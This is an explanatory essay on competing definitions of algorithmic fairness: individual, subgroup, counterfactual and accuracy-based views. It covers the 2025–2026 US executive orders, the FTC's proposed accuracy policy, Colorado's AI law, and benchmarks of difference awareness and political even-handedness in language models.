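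The choice is difficult because people with different traits may be alike in the way that matters. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), on medical forecasting, gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person who may have similar risks of stroke. Testing a language model also requires a way to judge whether two answers are alike. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three ways of measuring this, because a poor choice could miss unfair answers or flag fair ones.

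One solution is to learn the measure of similarity from human judgements. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use questions of the form "is individual i more similar to individual j or k?" In their experiments, a system that was fair by the estimated measure was about as fair by the true one. But the "true" measure here is the one underlying people's answers, and Fleisher objects that people have biases they are unaware of. Asking more people averages out random mistakes but not shared prejudices.

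Fleisher also objects to the idea that individual fairness defines fairness. A college could reject every applicant, and a risk tool could raise every defendant's score for no reason. Both would treat similar people alike, yet the people affected could rightly complain of unfairness. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose the rule that least harms its own interests. This would rule out the college's policy, since colleges want students, but it might not rule out the inflated scores if they don't harm the tool's owner.

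Ben-David and colleagues raise the related problem that the condition does not identify who has been treated unfairly. If a bank lends to only one of a hundred similar applicants, the easiest way to comply is to refuse that applicant too, which does nothing for the other 99.

Choosing a measure of similarity also requires a judgement about fairness. Fleisher describes a university whose model learns from past admissions decisions, which favoured white applicants, and copies that preference. The preference predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds back Black students. Another university treats a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because the test may be biased and Black students have less access to preparation. Each university can define a measure of similarity under which it treats similar applicants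 alike. Anyone who says that only one of them is acting fairly must already have decided which uses of race are fair.

His last objection is that some values cannot be put on a single scale. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and SAT scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee cannot decide between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and scores 20 points more, which clearly improves her application, but the committee still cannot decide. If the committee's indecision meant that the two were equally far from the ideal student, Claire would be no closer to it with her higher score. Fleisher concludes that no numerical measure can represent the committee's values.

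The objection about prior judgements is the most damaging of these, because it shows that individual fairness is circular as a definition. The condition is still useful as a check. Once people have agreed on a measure, they can use the condition to find decisions that are inconsistent with it, which Fleisher accepts as evidence of unfairness. The case of Bridget and Claire is less troubling in practice, because the condition only limits how differently the college may treat them. The committee can agree that they should have similar chances without ranking them.

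Similar people may also want different things. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) shows that giving them similar outcomes can leave the people this is meant to protect with outcomes they like less. For example, two equally qualified workers may both get night shifts when only one of them wants to work at night. An alternative rule, which economists call envy-freeness, is that nobody should prefer another person's outcome to their own.

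### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

The two bank applicants who both score 0.55 seem to show that the bank must choose between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict is only apparent. In his view, what divides people is their explanation of the gap between the groups, and each explanation has both an individual and a group version:

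| Explanation of the gap | Individual version | Group version |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people on their raw scores | Calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust scores for group, then compare people | Demographic parity |

In one example, a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. The college can require demographic parity, or it can treat an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group who scored 1600.

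The bank could do the same if it had evidence that its scores were 0.10 too low for group B. After the correction, a group B applicant who scored 0.55 is like a group A applicant who scored 0.65. Using the earlier lottery, the bank would give the group B applicant a 75% chance of a loan and a group A applicant who also scored 0.55 a 25% chance. The corrected scores of these two applicants differ by 0.10, so the applicants are 0.5 apart and the condition holds.

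Others see a real conflict. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, write that the two notions can conflict but can also complement each other, and that managing the trade-offs between values is still an open problem. Jacobs and Wallach, whose tests for proxies came up earlier, argue that the recent disputes over fairness definitions are really disputes about values. They want those values debated openly, because mathematics makes the debate less accessible to the people the systems affect.

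Mendez and Kampik use an example to show when treating similar people alike conflicts with selecting groups equally. Six people apply for loans, three from each of two groups, and the lender will approve four. Two people in each group are qualified, meaning they have the attribute that matters for the decision. Lending to those four satisfies both kinds of fairness. But if one group had only one qualified applicant, the lender could satisfy both only by giving qualified and unqualified applicants the same chance.

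Binns makes a good case that "individual" and "group" are misleading names for the two sides. A college that adjusts scores and one that requires parity may be acting on the same belief. But he accepts that comparing raw scores is incompatible with demographic parity if the groups' scores differ. Evidence can settle part of that dispute, such as how much expensive test preparation raises scores, but not whether a college should make up for disadvantages it did not cause, or which applicants should lose their places if it does. Jacobs and Wallach are right that those questions are about values.

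The matching measures in the table can also give different results. The lender who judged people by postcode had calibrated scores for both groups, but comparing individual applicants' credit histories would have exposed this practice. Similarly, a 100-point correction may be right on average but too large for an applicant from a wealthy family and too small for one who faced exceptional hardship.

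Binns adds that individual fairness does not treat people as individuals in the sense many people want, because a system that satisfies it still gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features. What he calls individual justice would require someone to consider each case afresh, including facts nobody thought to record. He suggests that machine learning may be the wrong tool if that is the goal.

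### Checking many subgroups

Between whole groups and single people lie subgroups, such as Black women or men over 60. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show how a system can pass every test on race and on sex while treating combinations of the two very differently. In a version of their example with 1,000 applicants, a system approves all the Black men and white women and nobody else:

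| Approved | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
| Total | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

The approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, but either 0% or 100% for each combination of race and sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It need not be deliberate, since they found similar but less extreme gaps after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), their follow-up study found that common methods for making systems fairer often work for single characteristics but leave large gaps for combinations.

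As with calibration, an imperfect system cannot realistically meet the requirement for every possible subgroup, so Kearns and colleagues consider only large subgroups defined by a simple rule based on protected characteristics. There may still be a great many of these. For example, eighteen yes-or-no characteristics produce 262,144 combinations.

An auditor can avoid checking subgroups one by one by looking for a rule that uses the protected characteristics to predict whom the system will flag. If a rule predicts well, the people it picks out form a subgroup with an unusual rate of being flagged. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a well-known learning problem for which no fast method is sure to work, but ordinary machine learning methods often do well enough. They then used the audit in training. One program proposes a system, another finds the subgroup that the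 system treats worst, and the first program adjusts the system. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected characteristics, this produced systems that were still usefully accurate and had roughly equal false positive rates across subgroups.

Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced it, points out that a score can be calibrated for a whole group while hiding differences that anyone with the data could see, as the postcode lender's scores do. A multicalibration program that checked credit history within each group would raise the scores of minority applicants with good histories from 50% to 80% and lower the other minority applicants' scores to 20%. Applicants with similar histories would then get similar scores, whatever their postcode.

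Someone still has to choose what to check. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that practical experiments commonly use a fixed list of groups that people can interpret. In *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta present a method they developed that does not need such a list, and report that hundreds of the company's models in live use include it. They also found that it often improved other measures of performance. The method suits a company that wants better scores, but a regulator concerned with a particular group would still need to check that group separately.

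*Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) points out that subgroup methods also assume the recorded features can approximately describe the people at risk of unfair treatment. A bank that records nothing about disability may be unable to tell that it is treating disabled applicants unfairly.

Comparing individuals does not guarantee protection for subgroups either. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that a developer can gerrymander scores while satisfying individual fairness, and argues that the condition is very weak for some choices of features and distance measure.

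### What each comparison is for

Comparing individuals is most useful for complaints and appeals, especially where people agree on a short list of relevant facts. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, two cases are enough to prove that similar people were treated differently. For example, a rejected student can name a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Nobody can prove a gap between groups that way, because adding or removing one person can change the verdict, and nobody can tell from the gap which members suffered from it.

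Group comparisons are better at finding a bias built into the measure of similarity. If inspectors wrongly record honest people in group A as fraudsters, a tool may still treat claimants with identical records identically, so no pair of files will look suspicious. The difference between groups will appear only in the totals. For this reason, Fleisher recommends using both kinds of test.

Subgroup checks make sense for a bank or online platform that has enough records to tell a real difference from chance. The welfare office, with 2,000 claims, could compare men and women within each of its two groups. If it checked all 262,144 combinations of 18 characteristics, more than 99% would be empty.

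## The view that changing a person's group should not change the decision

A causal definition compares a person with the same person as they would have been in another group, whereas individual fairness compares two different people. Its supporters start from the ordinary meaning of discrimination, which is being treated worse because of one's group. American employment law also uses the phrase "because of". *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 decision in which the Supreme Court explained the test as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes.

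A gap in outcomes between groups cannot show whether changing a person's group would change the decision. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. Within departments, women were admitted at about the same rate as men, but women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. Whether the university rejected women because of their sex depends on how sex, choice of department and admission are connected.

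### A definition and a loan

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the causal view its best-known mathematical form. For a loan applicant in group B, it requires that:

P(approved, had the applicant been in A | applicant's record) = P(approved, as a member of B | applicant's record)

Calculating the left-hand side requires a causal model, a diagram of which facts affect which others, with an equation for each. The lender first uses the applicant's record to estimate the personal factors that group membership does not affect. It then changes the applicant's group in the model and uses the equations to calculate what the rest of the record and the decision would have been.

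Suppose past segregation has put all of group A in the west of a city and all of group B in the east, where the same person would earn $4,000 a year less. A lender takes each applicant's income in thousands of dollars, subtracts 5 points if the applicant lives in the east, and approves scores of at least 30. It never asks about group. Group membership can still affect the decision along two paths:

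group → neighbourhood → decision

group → neighbourhood → income → decision

Dana and Robin, both in group B, earn $28,000 and $31,000. They score 23 and 26, so the lender refuses them. If they had been in group A, they would have lived in the west, avoided the penalty and earned $32,000 and $35,000. The lender would then have approved both, so it violates counterfactual fairness.

Path-based definitions object only to some of these effects. A critic might think that the lender should answer for its own postcode penalty but not for the city's wages. The verdict then changes:

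| Paths treated as unfair | Dana's score if in group A | Robin's score if in group A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23 (refused) | 26 (refused) |
| Neighbourhood → decision | 28 (refused) | 31 (approved) |
| Both | 32 (approved) | 35 (approved) |

The same two refusals can be judged fair to both applicants, unfair to Robin alone, or unfair to both, depending on which paths one accepts as fair. In the Berkeley case, Kusner and colleagues would accept the path through choice of department if applicants chose freely. Someone who thinks society steers women away from certain subjects could reject it.

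*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that some causal definitions, such as "no proxy discrimination", apply to whole groups. Kusner and colleagues want a guarantee for individuals, because the average effect could be zero even if a system harms half of a group and favours the other half.

### Changing a sign or changing a life

"Had the applicant been in another group" can mean two things. On a sign-only reading, the tester changes only what reveals the person's group, such as the name on a CV. The court in Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, discussed in the online magazine Phenomenal World (2019), asked what the employer would have done had the employee's race been different "and everything else had been the same". On a whole-life reading, the tester also changes everything that group membership would have affected, such as schooling, address and income.

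In Kusner and colleagues' definition, changing a person's group also changes everything in their life that the group affects, but others often describe the definition as changing the group alone. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) says that all other attributes must remain constant, and Carey and Wu say much the same.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the lender drops its postcode penalty and adds 4 points for every applicant in group B, to make up for lower wages in the east. Dana now scores 32 and gets her loan, as she would have in group A, so the lender passes the whole-life test. But if someone changes only the group on her form, she loses the 4 points and the lender refuses her, so it fails the sign-only test.

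### Deleting the group from the data

Removing the group field does not guarantee that a system will pass either test. Job applications still contain names, schools and clubs that can indicate a person's group, so changing one of these may change a language model's answer. A lender that knows only an applicant's postcode and income still uses facts that would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group.

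Deleting the field for race can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but knows who drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to that race. Two drivers with an aggression of 3, the second of whom belongs to that race, then have a liking for red of 3 and 5. An insurer that sees only the liking for red charges the second driver more. If it also knows race, it can subtract the 2 and charge them equally. Kusner and colleagues prove that ordinary linear regression makes this correction when it has both variables.

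However, including a person's group as an input does not always make a model fair. In another example, race affects where people live because of segregation, and heavy policing inflates arrests in some neighbourhoods. A model that predicts arrests from both race and neighbourhood is still unfair.

### What the causal model assumes

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex had biased all of these grades and scores. In one version, they estimated the part of each student's earlier results that race and sex could explain, and made predictions from the rest. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used race, sex, earlier grades and exam scores, and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

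The method loses little accuracy, but it assumes that the remainder measures ability and that the whole average difference between races is distortion. This is close to the "we're all equal" assumption behind demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues say that their approach makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant, because it aims at a corrected outcome that group membership does not affect. The two criteria still conflict when they are applied to the recorded outcome.

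*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups), and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) disagrees. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, points out that different causal models can fit the same data, so a system with equal selection rates may be counterfactually fair under one model and unfair under another.

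The distinction matters because a lender can equalize selection rates while still choosing carelessly within one group, like the welfare office that picked people at random. A capable applicant it refused might have got a loan as a member of the other group. Rosenblatt's proposal to preserve the order of individuals within each group would rule this out. The two definitions do coincide in simple cases. Kusner and colleagues proved that parity follows when the lender can work out the relevant personal factors exactly from the applicant's record and group.

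Silva's point also counts against the definition, because no one can tell from data which of the competing models is right. Kusner and colleagues accept that counterfactual assumptions are generally impossible to disprove, even with experiments, and recommend treating any model as provisional. So two experts could agree on every record and still disagree about whether the lender wronged Dana.

### Policies that nobody would choose

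Even with a correct model, the definition can lead to bad policies. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only their race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores. The college wants its students to graduate and wants to admit more people from a disadvantaged group.

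For each causal definition tested, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more of the disadvantaged group. Under mild conditions, this kind of result provably holds for almost every population, with a partial exception for one definition. This means that everyone who values graduation, and is neutral or positive about diversity, would prefer some other policy. It does not mean that every racial group ends up worse off.

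Under counterfactual fairness, the college had to choose students by lottery, with the same chance for every applicant. The definition requires the chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted to equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. None of them has a better chance than hers, so they must all have the same chance as her. If she might have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have that chance. The same argument, starting from the other group, shows that everyone in her own group must have it too. If the records also included age, the college could select by age, because race does not affect it, but still not by test score.

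The proof fails if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same amount. The college could then use a separate threshold for each group. Dana's lender is in this position, because moving west adds $4,000 to anyone's income, and the law-school model described above makes a similar assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

A defender could reply that discrimination is wrong even when it produces more graduates. This is a fair answer to the general theorem, which rests on judging policies only by their results. But it is a weak defence of the lottery, because people who object to the effect of race on test scores rarely want a college to ignore how well prepared its applicants are.

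### Whether race can be a cause

A deeper objection is that "the same person, but of another race" makes no sense. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the causal test treats race as a sign, such as skin colour, that could be switched without changing anything else about the person. Most scholars think that slavery, segregation and immigration law created racial categories. On that view, race shapes a person's schooling and housing, and how others interpret their qualifications. She compares isolating the effect of race to measuring the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions and language.

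Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this argument to causal diagrams. These diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that one arrow can be changed while the others stay the same. But Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it would be a mistake to draw them as effects of being Catholic and then hold them fixed. Similarly, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society. Without such meanings, rejecting a woman for her sex would be like rejecting someone for having attached earlobes, which is irrational and perhaps cruel but not discrimination in the usual sense.

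The whole-life reading also makes it hard to say who a person's counterpart is. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart might be a student at the same school with 3.7, one there with 3.9 to allow for the school's racial gap in grades, or one at a mostly white school nearby with 3.82 to allow for the national gap. All these gaps are real, so the facts cannot determine which comparison is fair. Hu concludes that people first decide what is unfair and then draw the causal diagram to match.

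Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, which may each be possible even if nobody could make them all together. A more common answer, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call the predominant view, is that the relevant cause is the decision-maker's perception of race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, notes that this cannot explain everything, since one employer's perception did not cause an applicant's earlier schooling. He says that experimenters change a signal of race to learn about race itself. Similarly, nobody can turn a forged painting into an original, but an auction house could learn what authenticity is worth by listing an original as a forgery, even though the listing and authenticity are different things.

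Mossé and colleagues worry that names and schools may be part of race rather than signals of it. They treat race as a summary of more detailed facts, just as "red" summarizes crimson and scarlet. Changing crimson to cyan is one way to change red to blue, and changing a name can likewise be one way to change race. This view avoids the modularity problem, but it does not determine which details to change. The Supreme Court faced that choice in a 2020 case about a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom it would also have fired.

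These replies are enough to defend the sign-only test. Even Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments with names can provide evidence of discrimination, although she thinks they do so because people already agree that equally qualified applicants deserve equal treatment. The whole-life test is harder to defend because, as Weinberger says of a rejected job candidate, someone who had lived her whole life as a member of another race might never have applied.

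### Uses for a causal test

The sign-only test suits complaints that a decision-maker reacted to a person's race or sex. It doesn't require a model of the person's life, and an auditor can run it on a language model by changing the name on an application. But it wouldn't catch the lender's postcode penalty unless the auditor also treated the postcode as a sign of group membership.

Path-based definitions are most useful when developers are designing a system, especially if they know how a particular distortion arises. If good evidence showed that the same people earn $4,000 less in the east, the lender and its critics could argue about whether to correct for that. The diagram would make clear which effect they disagreed about, though it would not settle the argument.

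Full counterfactual fairness suits an institution that wants to remove every effect of group membership from its decisions and can defend its causal model. It is a poor basis for certifying a system as fair, because a different causal model could reverse the result. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather use causal reasoning to predict the results of each policy. The college would estimate how many students from each group would graduate under each admissions rule, and then decide how much weight to give diversity.

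## The view that bias is a departure from accuracy or neutrality

The definitions so far compare people or groups with each other. Under another view, which the US government now promotes, a model is biased when its developer has steered its answers away from the truth or, on questions without an agreed answer, away from even-handedness. This includes steering answers to make results equal across groups.

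The case for this view is strongest for factual questions. Someone who asks a chatbot what share of large companies have female chief executives wants to know the figure. A developer who finds the figure unjust and trains the model to give a higher one replaces the user's aim with its own, without the user knowing. People campaigning to change the figure may need the true one most. In February 2024, this kind of steering led Google's Gemini to draw Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

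The same argument applies to scores. When the invented welfare office used a lottery to equalise its error rates, it misjudged 20% of the 2,000 claims, up from 14%. A caseworker who did not know about the lottery would trust group B's flags too much. Supporters of the accuracy view would also object to Danks and London's idea of deliberately training a system on data that misdescribe the present population, at least if the developer kept this secret.

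### The American orders and the FTC

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The order requires language models bought by agencies to meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also lists ideas the administration objects to, including "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

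Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC published its explanation for comment on 1 July 2026, almost four months late (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). Both sitting commissioners voted for it.

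The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company misleads consumers if it secretly steers its AI system towards a goal other than giving the best answer it can. Companies sell these systems as tools for solving problems, which implies that the systems aim for the best answer, and consumers believe this. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC's example of misleading consumers is a model trained to distort factual answers to correct what its developer believes are "historical injustices". The FTC says that obeying a state law does not excuse the deception, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

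A company can avoid the charge by disclosing its aims, but only if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The FTC also exempts hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, though a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often they occur.

Bias in the FTC's sense therefore depends on purpose and secrecy. The definition excludes a model that is badly wrong about one group because of poor training data, but includes a small deliberate correction that nobody disclosed. Auditors cannot distinguish these cases from outputs alone, because outputs show the error but not the reason for it.

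The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal.

### Colorado's definition

The state law that both the December order and the FTC singled out used nearly the opposite definition. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of their race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. The definition did not require intent, and it excluded using a system to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

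Developers and users of "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. They would also have had to carry out annual impact assessments and report algorithmic discrimination to the state's attorney general, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment accurately but approves far fewer applicants of one race. The model is unbiased under the accuracy view, but it might have been discriminatory under Colorado's definition, depending on whether the gap counted as justified under the law. A developer that then adjusted the model to narrow the gap without telling anyone would have reduced its risk of breaking Colorado's law but created the kind of case that worries the FTC. In his December order, Trump complained that the Colorado law might "force AI models to produce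 false results".

The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and the legislature moved its start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes. Stateline reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law and that the US Justice Department supported the suit. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending.

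Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers and requires transparency, documentation and certain rights for the people affected. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it omits the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's suit could delay it. The attorney general filed draft rules in August.

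Discrimination by an AI system can still be illegal in Colorado under ordinary civil rights law. The FTC also objects that the new act might make a developer liable for discrimination that results from how a customer uses its product, and that the developer might alter the product's answers to protect itself.

Moriarty doubts that either version of the law conflicts with the federal ban on deception. A company could obey both by adjusting its system and disclosing the change. The FTC might reply, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that such laws make secret distortion more likely because the adjustments are hard to describe fully. That is a reason to improve the disclosures, but a weak reason to strike down a law that does not require companies to hide anything.

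### Accurate about what?

Civil rights groups reject the idea that fairness and accuracy conflict. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment that eight other organisations also signed, argues that bias causes inaccurate results. Facial recognition, for example, has been less accurate for women and for Black and Asian people, so removing that bias means fewer mistakes. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* likewise accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

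The groups are right about systems with poor data or the wrong target, such as the health-care program that predicted costs instead of illness. But equalising results can reduce accuracy, as it did in the welfare office's lottery. That loss is real only if the records are right. An "accurate" tool may be accurate only about arrests, costs or the opinions of past inspectors. The FTC's theory doesn't help a developer decide which of these a customer reasonably expects.

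The Lawyers' Committee describes a tenant-screening tool that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black applicants. It says that under the FTC's reasoning, a company that tried to fix the tool would be deceiving its customers. That claim goes too far if the applicants are equally likely to pay the rent, since the fix would make the tool more accurate. The risk is greater when the company suspects that its records are distorted but cannot prove it. It might leave the tool alone because nobody has clearly explained how large a correction the FTC would accept.

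The same comment points out that the FTC cites no consumer whom a company deceived by complying with a civil rights or AI law. The only state law the FTC names was largely repealed before it applied. This is a good objection to the need for a new policy, though the Gemini pictures show that undisclosed steering does happen. The Lawyers' Committee also disputes the FTC's claim that Americans trust AI, citing surveys in which they say they distrust it. Both can be true, because people who distrust chatbots in general may still not check what a chatbot tells them.

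CyberScoop reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, took a middle position. They wrote that companies "must not falsify facts in the name of fairness" but must also prevent discrimination, and they asked the FTC to make clear that anti-discrimination work would remain lawful.

### Neutral compared with what?

In a joint comment, three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), object that no neutral model exists from which a developer could depart. They start with how developers build a language model. Pre-training teaches it patterns in text, which are not the same as facts about the world. The result is a poor assistant, so developers train it further, often by asking people which of several answers they prefer. Those preferences reflect the raters' values, and even a representative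 sample of raters would pass on the norms of their own society and time.

They think accuracy is easy to define for a system that diagnoses disease from labelled examples, harder for one that judges job applications, and incoherent for the overall behaviour of a language model. They compare calling that behaviour accurate to calling a search engine's ranking "accurate". But they accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. Their argument therefore rules out a general verdict that a model is neutral or biased, but not criticism of a particular false answer and the training that produced it.

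Their legal objection is that choosing what a model says is protected speech. They imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial policy or print a permanent warning, on the grounds that readers expect the truth. A later administration could use the same power against what models say about climate science or vaccines.

Conservatives and libertarians share much of this concern. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state rules is a problem, and counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills pending across the country. But its *R Street Comment on FTC Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) opposes "algorithmic speech policing" at the federal level. R Street also doubts that the FTC could prove deception when most chatbots already carry disclaimers. The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually defends business, said the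 FTC must not become the "Federal Truth Commission".

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, wants the FTC to adopt the policy in full. It claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to present liberal values as neutral truth, and that a reasonable consumer would not expect this from a product advertised as useful and reliable.

Moriarty's reading of the proposal partly answers the free-speech objection. He says the proposal covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' outputs, so a company may sell a slanted chatbot if it is open about the slant. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to argue that misleading commercial claims have no constitutional protection. But to show that a company's claim of accuracy was false, the FTC would have to decide which of the model's answers were distorted, and its critics don't want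 it to make that judgement on political questions.

The choice of examples adds to their suspicion. CyberScoop found that Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, appears more than half a dozen times in the proposal's footnotes. Musk has openly intervened when he disliked answers from xAI's chatbot Grok, but the FTC mentions Grok only for an advertisement calling it "truth-seeking". Adjusting a model to match its owner's opinions without telling users fits the FTC's definition as well as any example in the footnotes.

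### When identical treatment is the mistake

The accuracy view is most useful for exposing a fault in common tests of language models. Many of these tests change the group a person belongs to and count any change in the answer as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) argues that a good model sometimes has to treat groups differently. For example, the American military draft applies to men but not to women, so an accurate answer about who can be drafted depends on the person's sex.

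They wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in all. Half of the sets are descriptive, meaning that facts such as the content of a law decide the answer. The rest are normative and depend on values. One normative set asks which of two statements is more harmful, on the reasoning that calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists. In each set, half of the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike.

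The researchers gave each model two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction between groups on which the model makes the correct one. Contextual awareness is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that call for a distinction and 1,000 that don't. It correctly distinguishes between groups on 600 of the first set and wrongly does so on 200 of the second. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 800 = 75%. A model that always treated groups alike would have a difference awareness of zero, although it would pass any test that measured only unequal treatment.

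Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Llama and Gemma. Some models that were nearly perfect on established fairness tests did much worse on these questions. More capable models tended to be better at recognising when a distinction was inappropriate, but not at making one when it was needed. Telling models to avoid bias, a common remedy, made them less likely to draw the distinctions the questions required.

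Suppose a 19-year-old American asks whether the military draft law covers them, first as a man and then as a woman. A model that answers "yes" and then "no" is right both times. It passes the test of difference awareness but fails a name-swap test that requires identical answers. A model that answers "yes" both times gets the opposite results.

The descriptive questions fit the accuracy view well, because anyone can look up the law. The normative questions do not, because a supporter of the July 2025 order might regard the ranking of insults as an ideological judgement that a model should not make. The researchers are right to separate the two kinds, since a low score on the descriptive questions is a factual failing, whereas a low score on the normative questions may only mean that a model disagrees with the people who wrote the test.

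### Measuring political bias

Political questions rarely have answers that can be looked up, so tests of political bias measure even-handedness instead. OpenAI and Anthropic published their methods a month apart in late 2025 and define even-handedness differently. Both have since replaced the models they tested, so the definitions are now more interesting than the scores.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) evaluates answers one at a time. The company wrote about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side when the user had not asked for that, and refusing to answer for no good reason.

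The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. They showed little bias on neutral prompts and more on emotional ones, and strongly worded liberal prompts biased their answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed political bias. That figure is hard to compare with the test results because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

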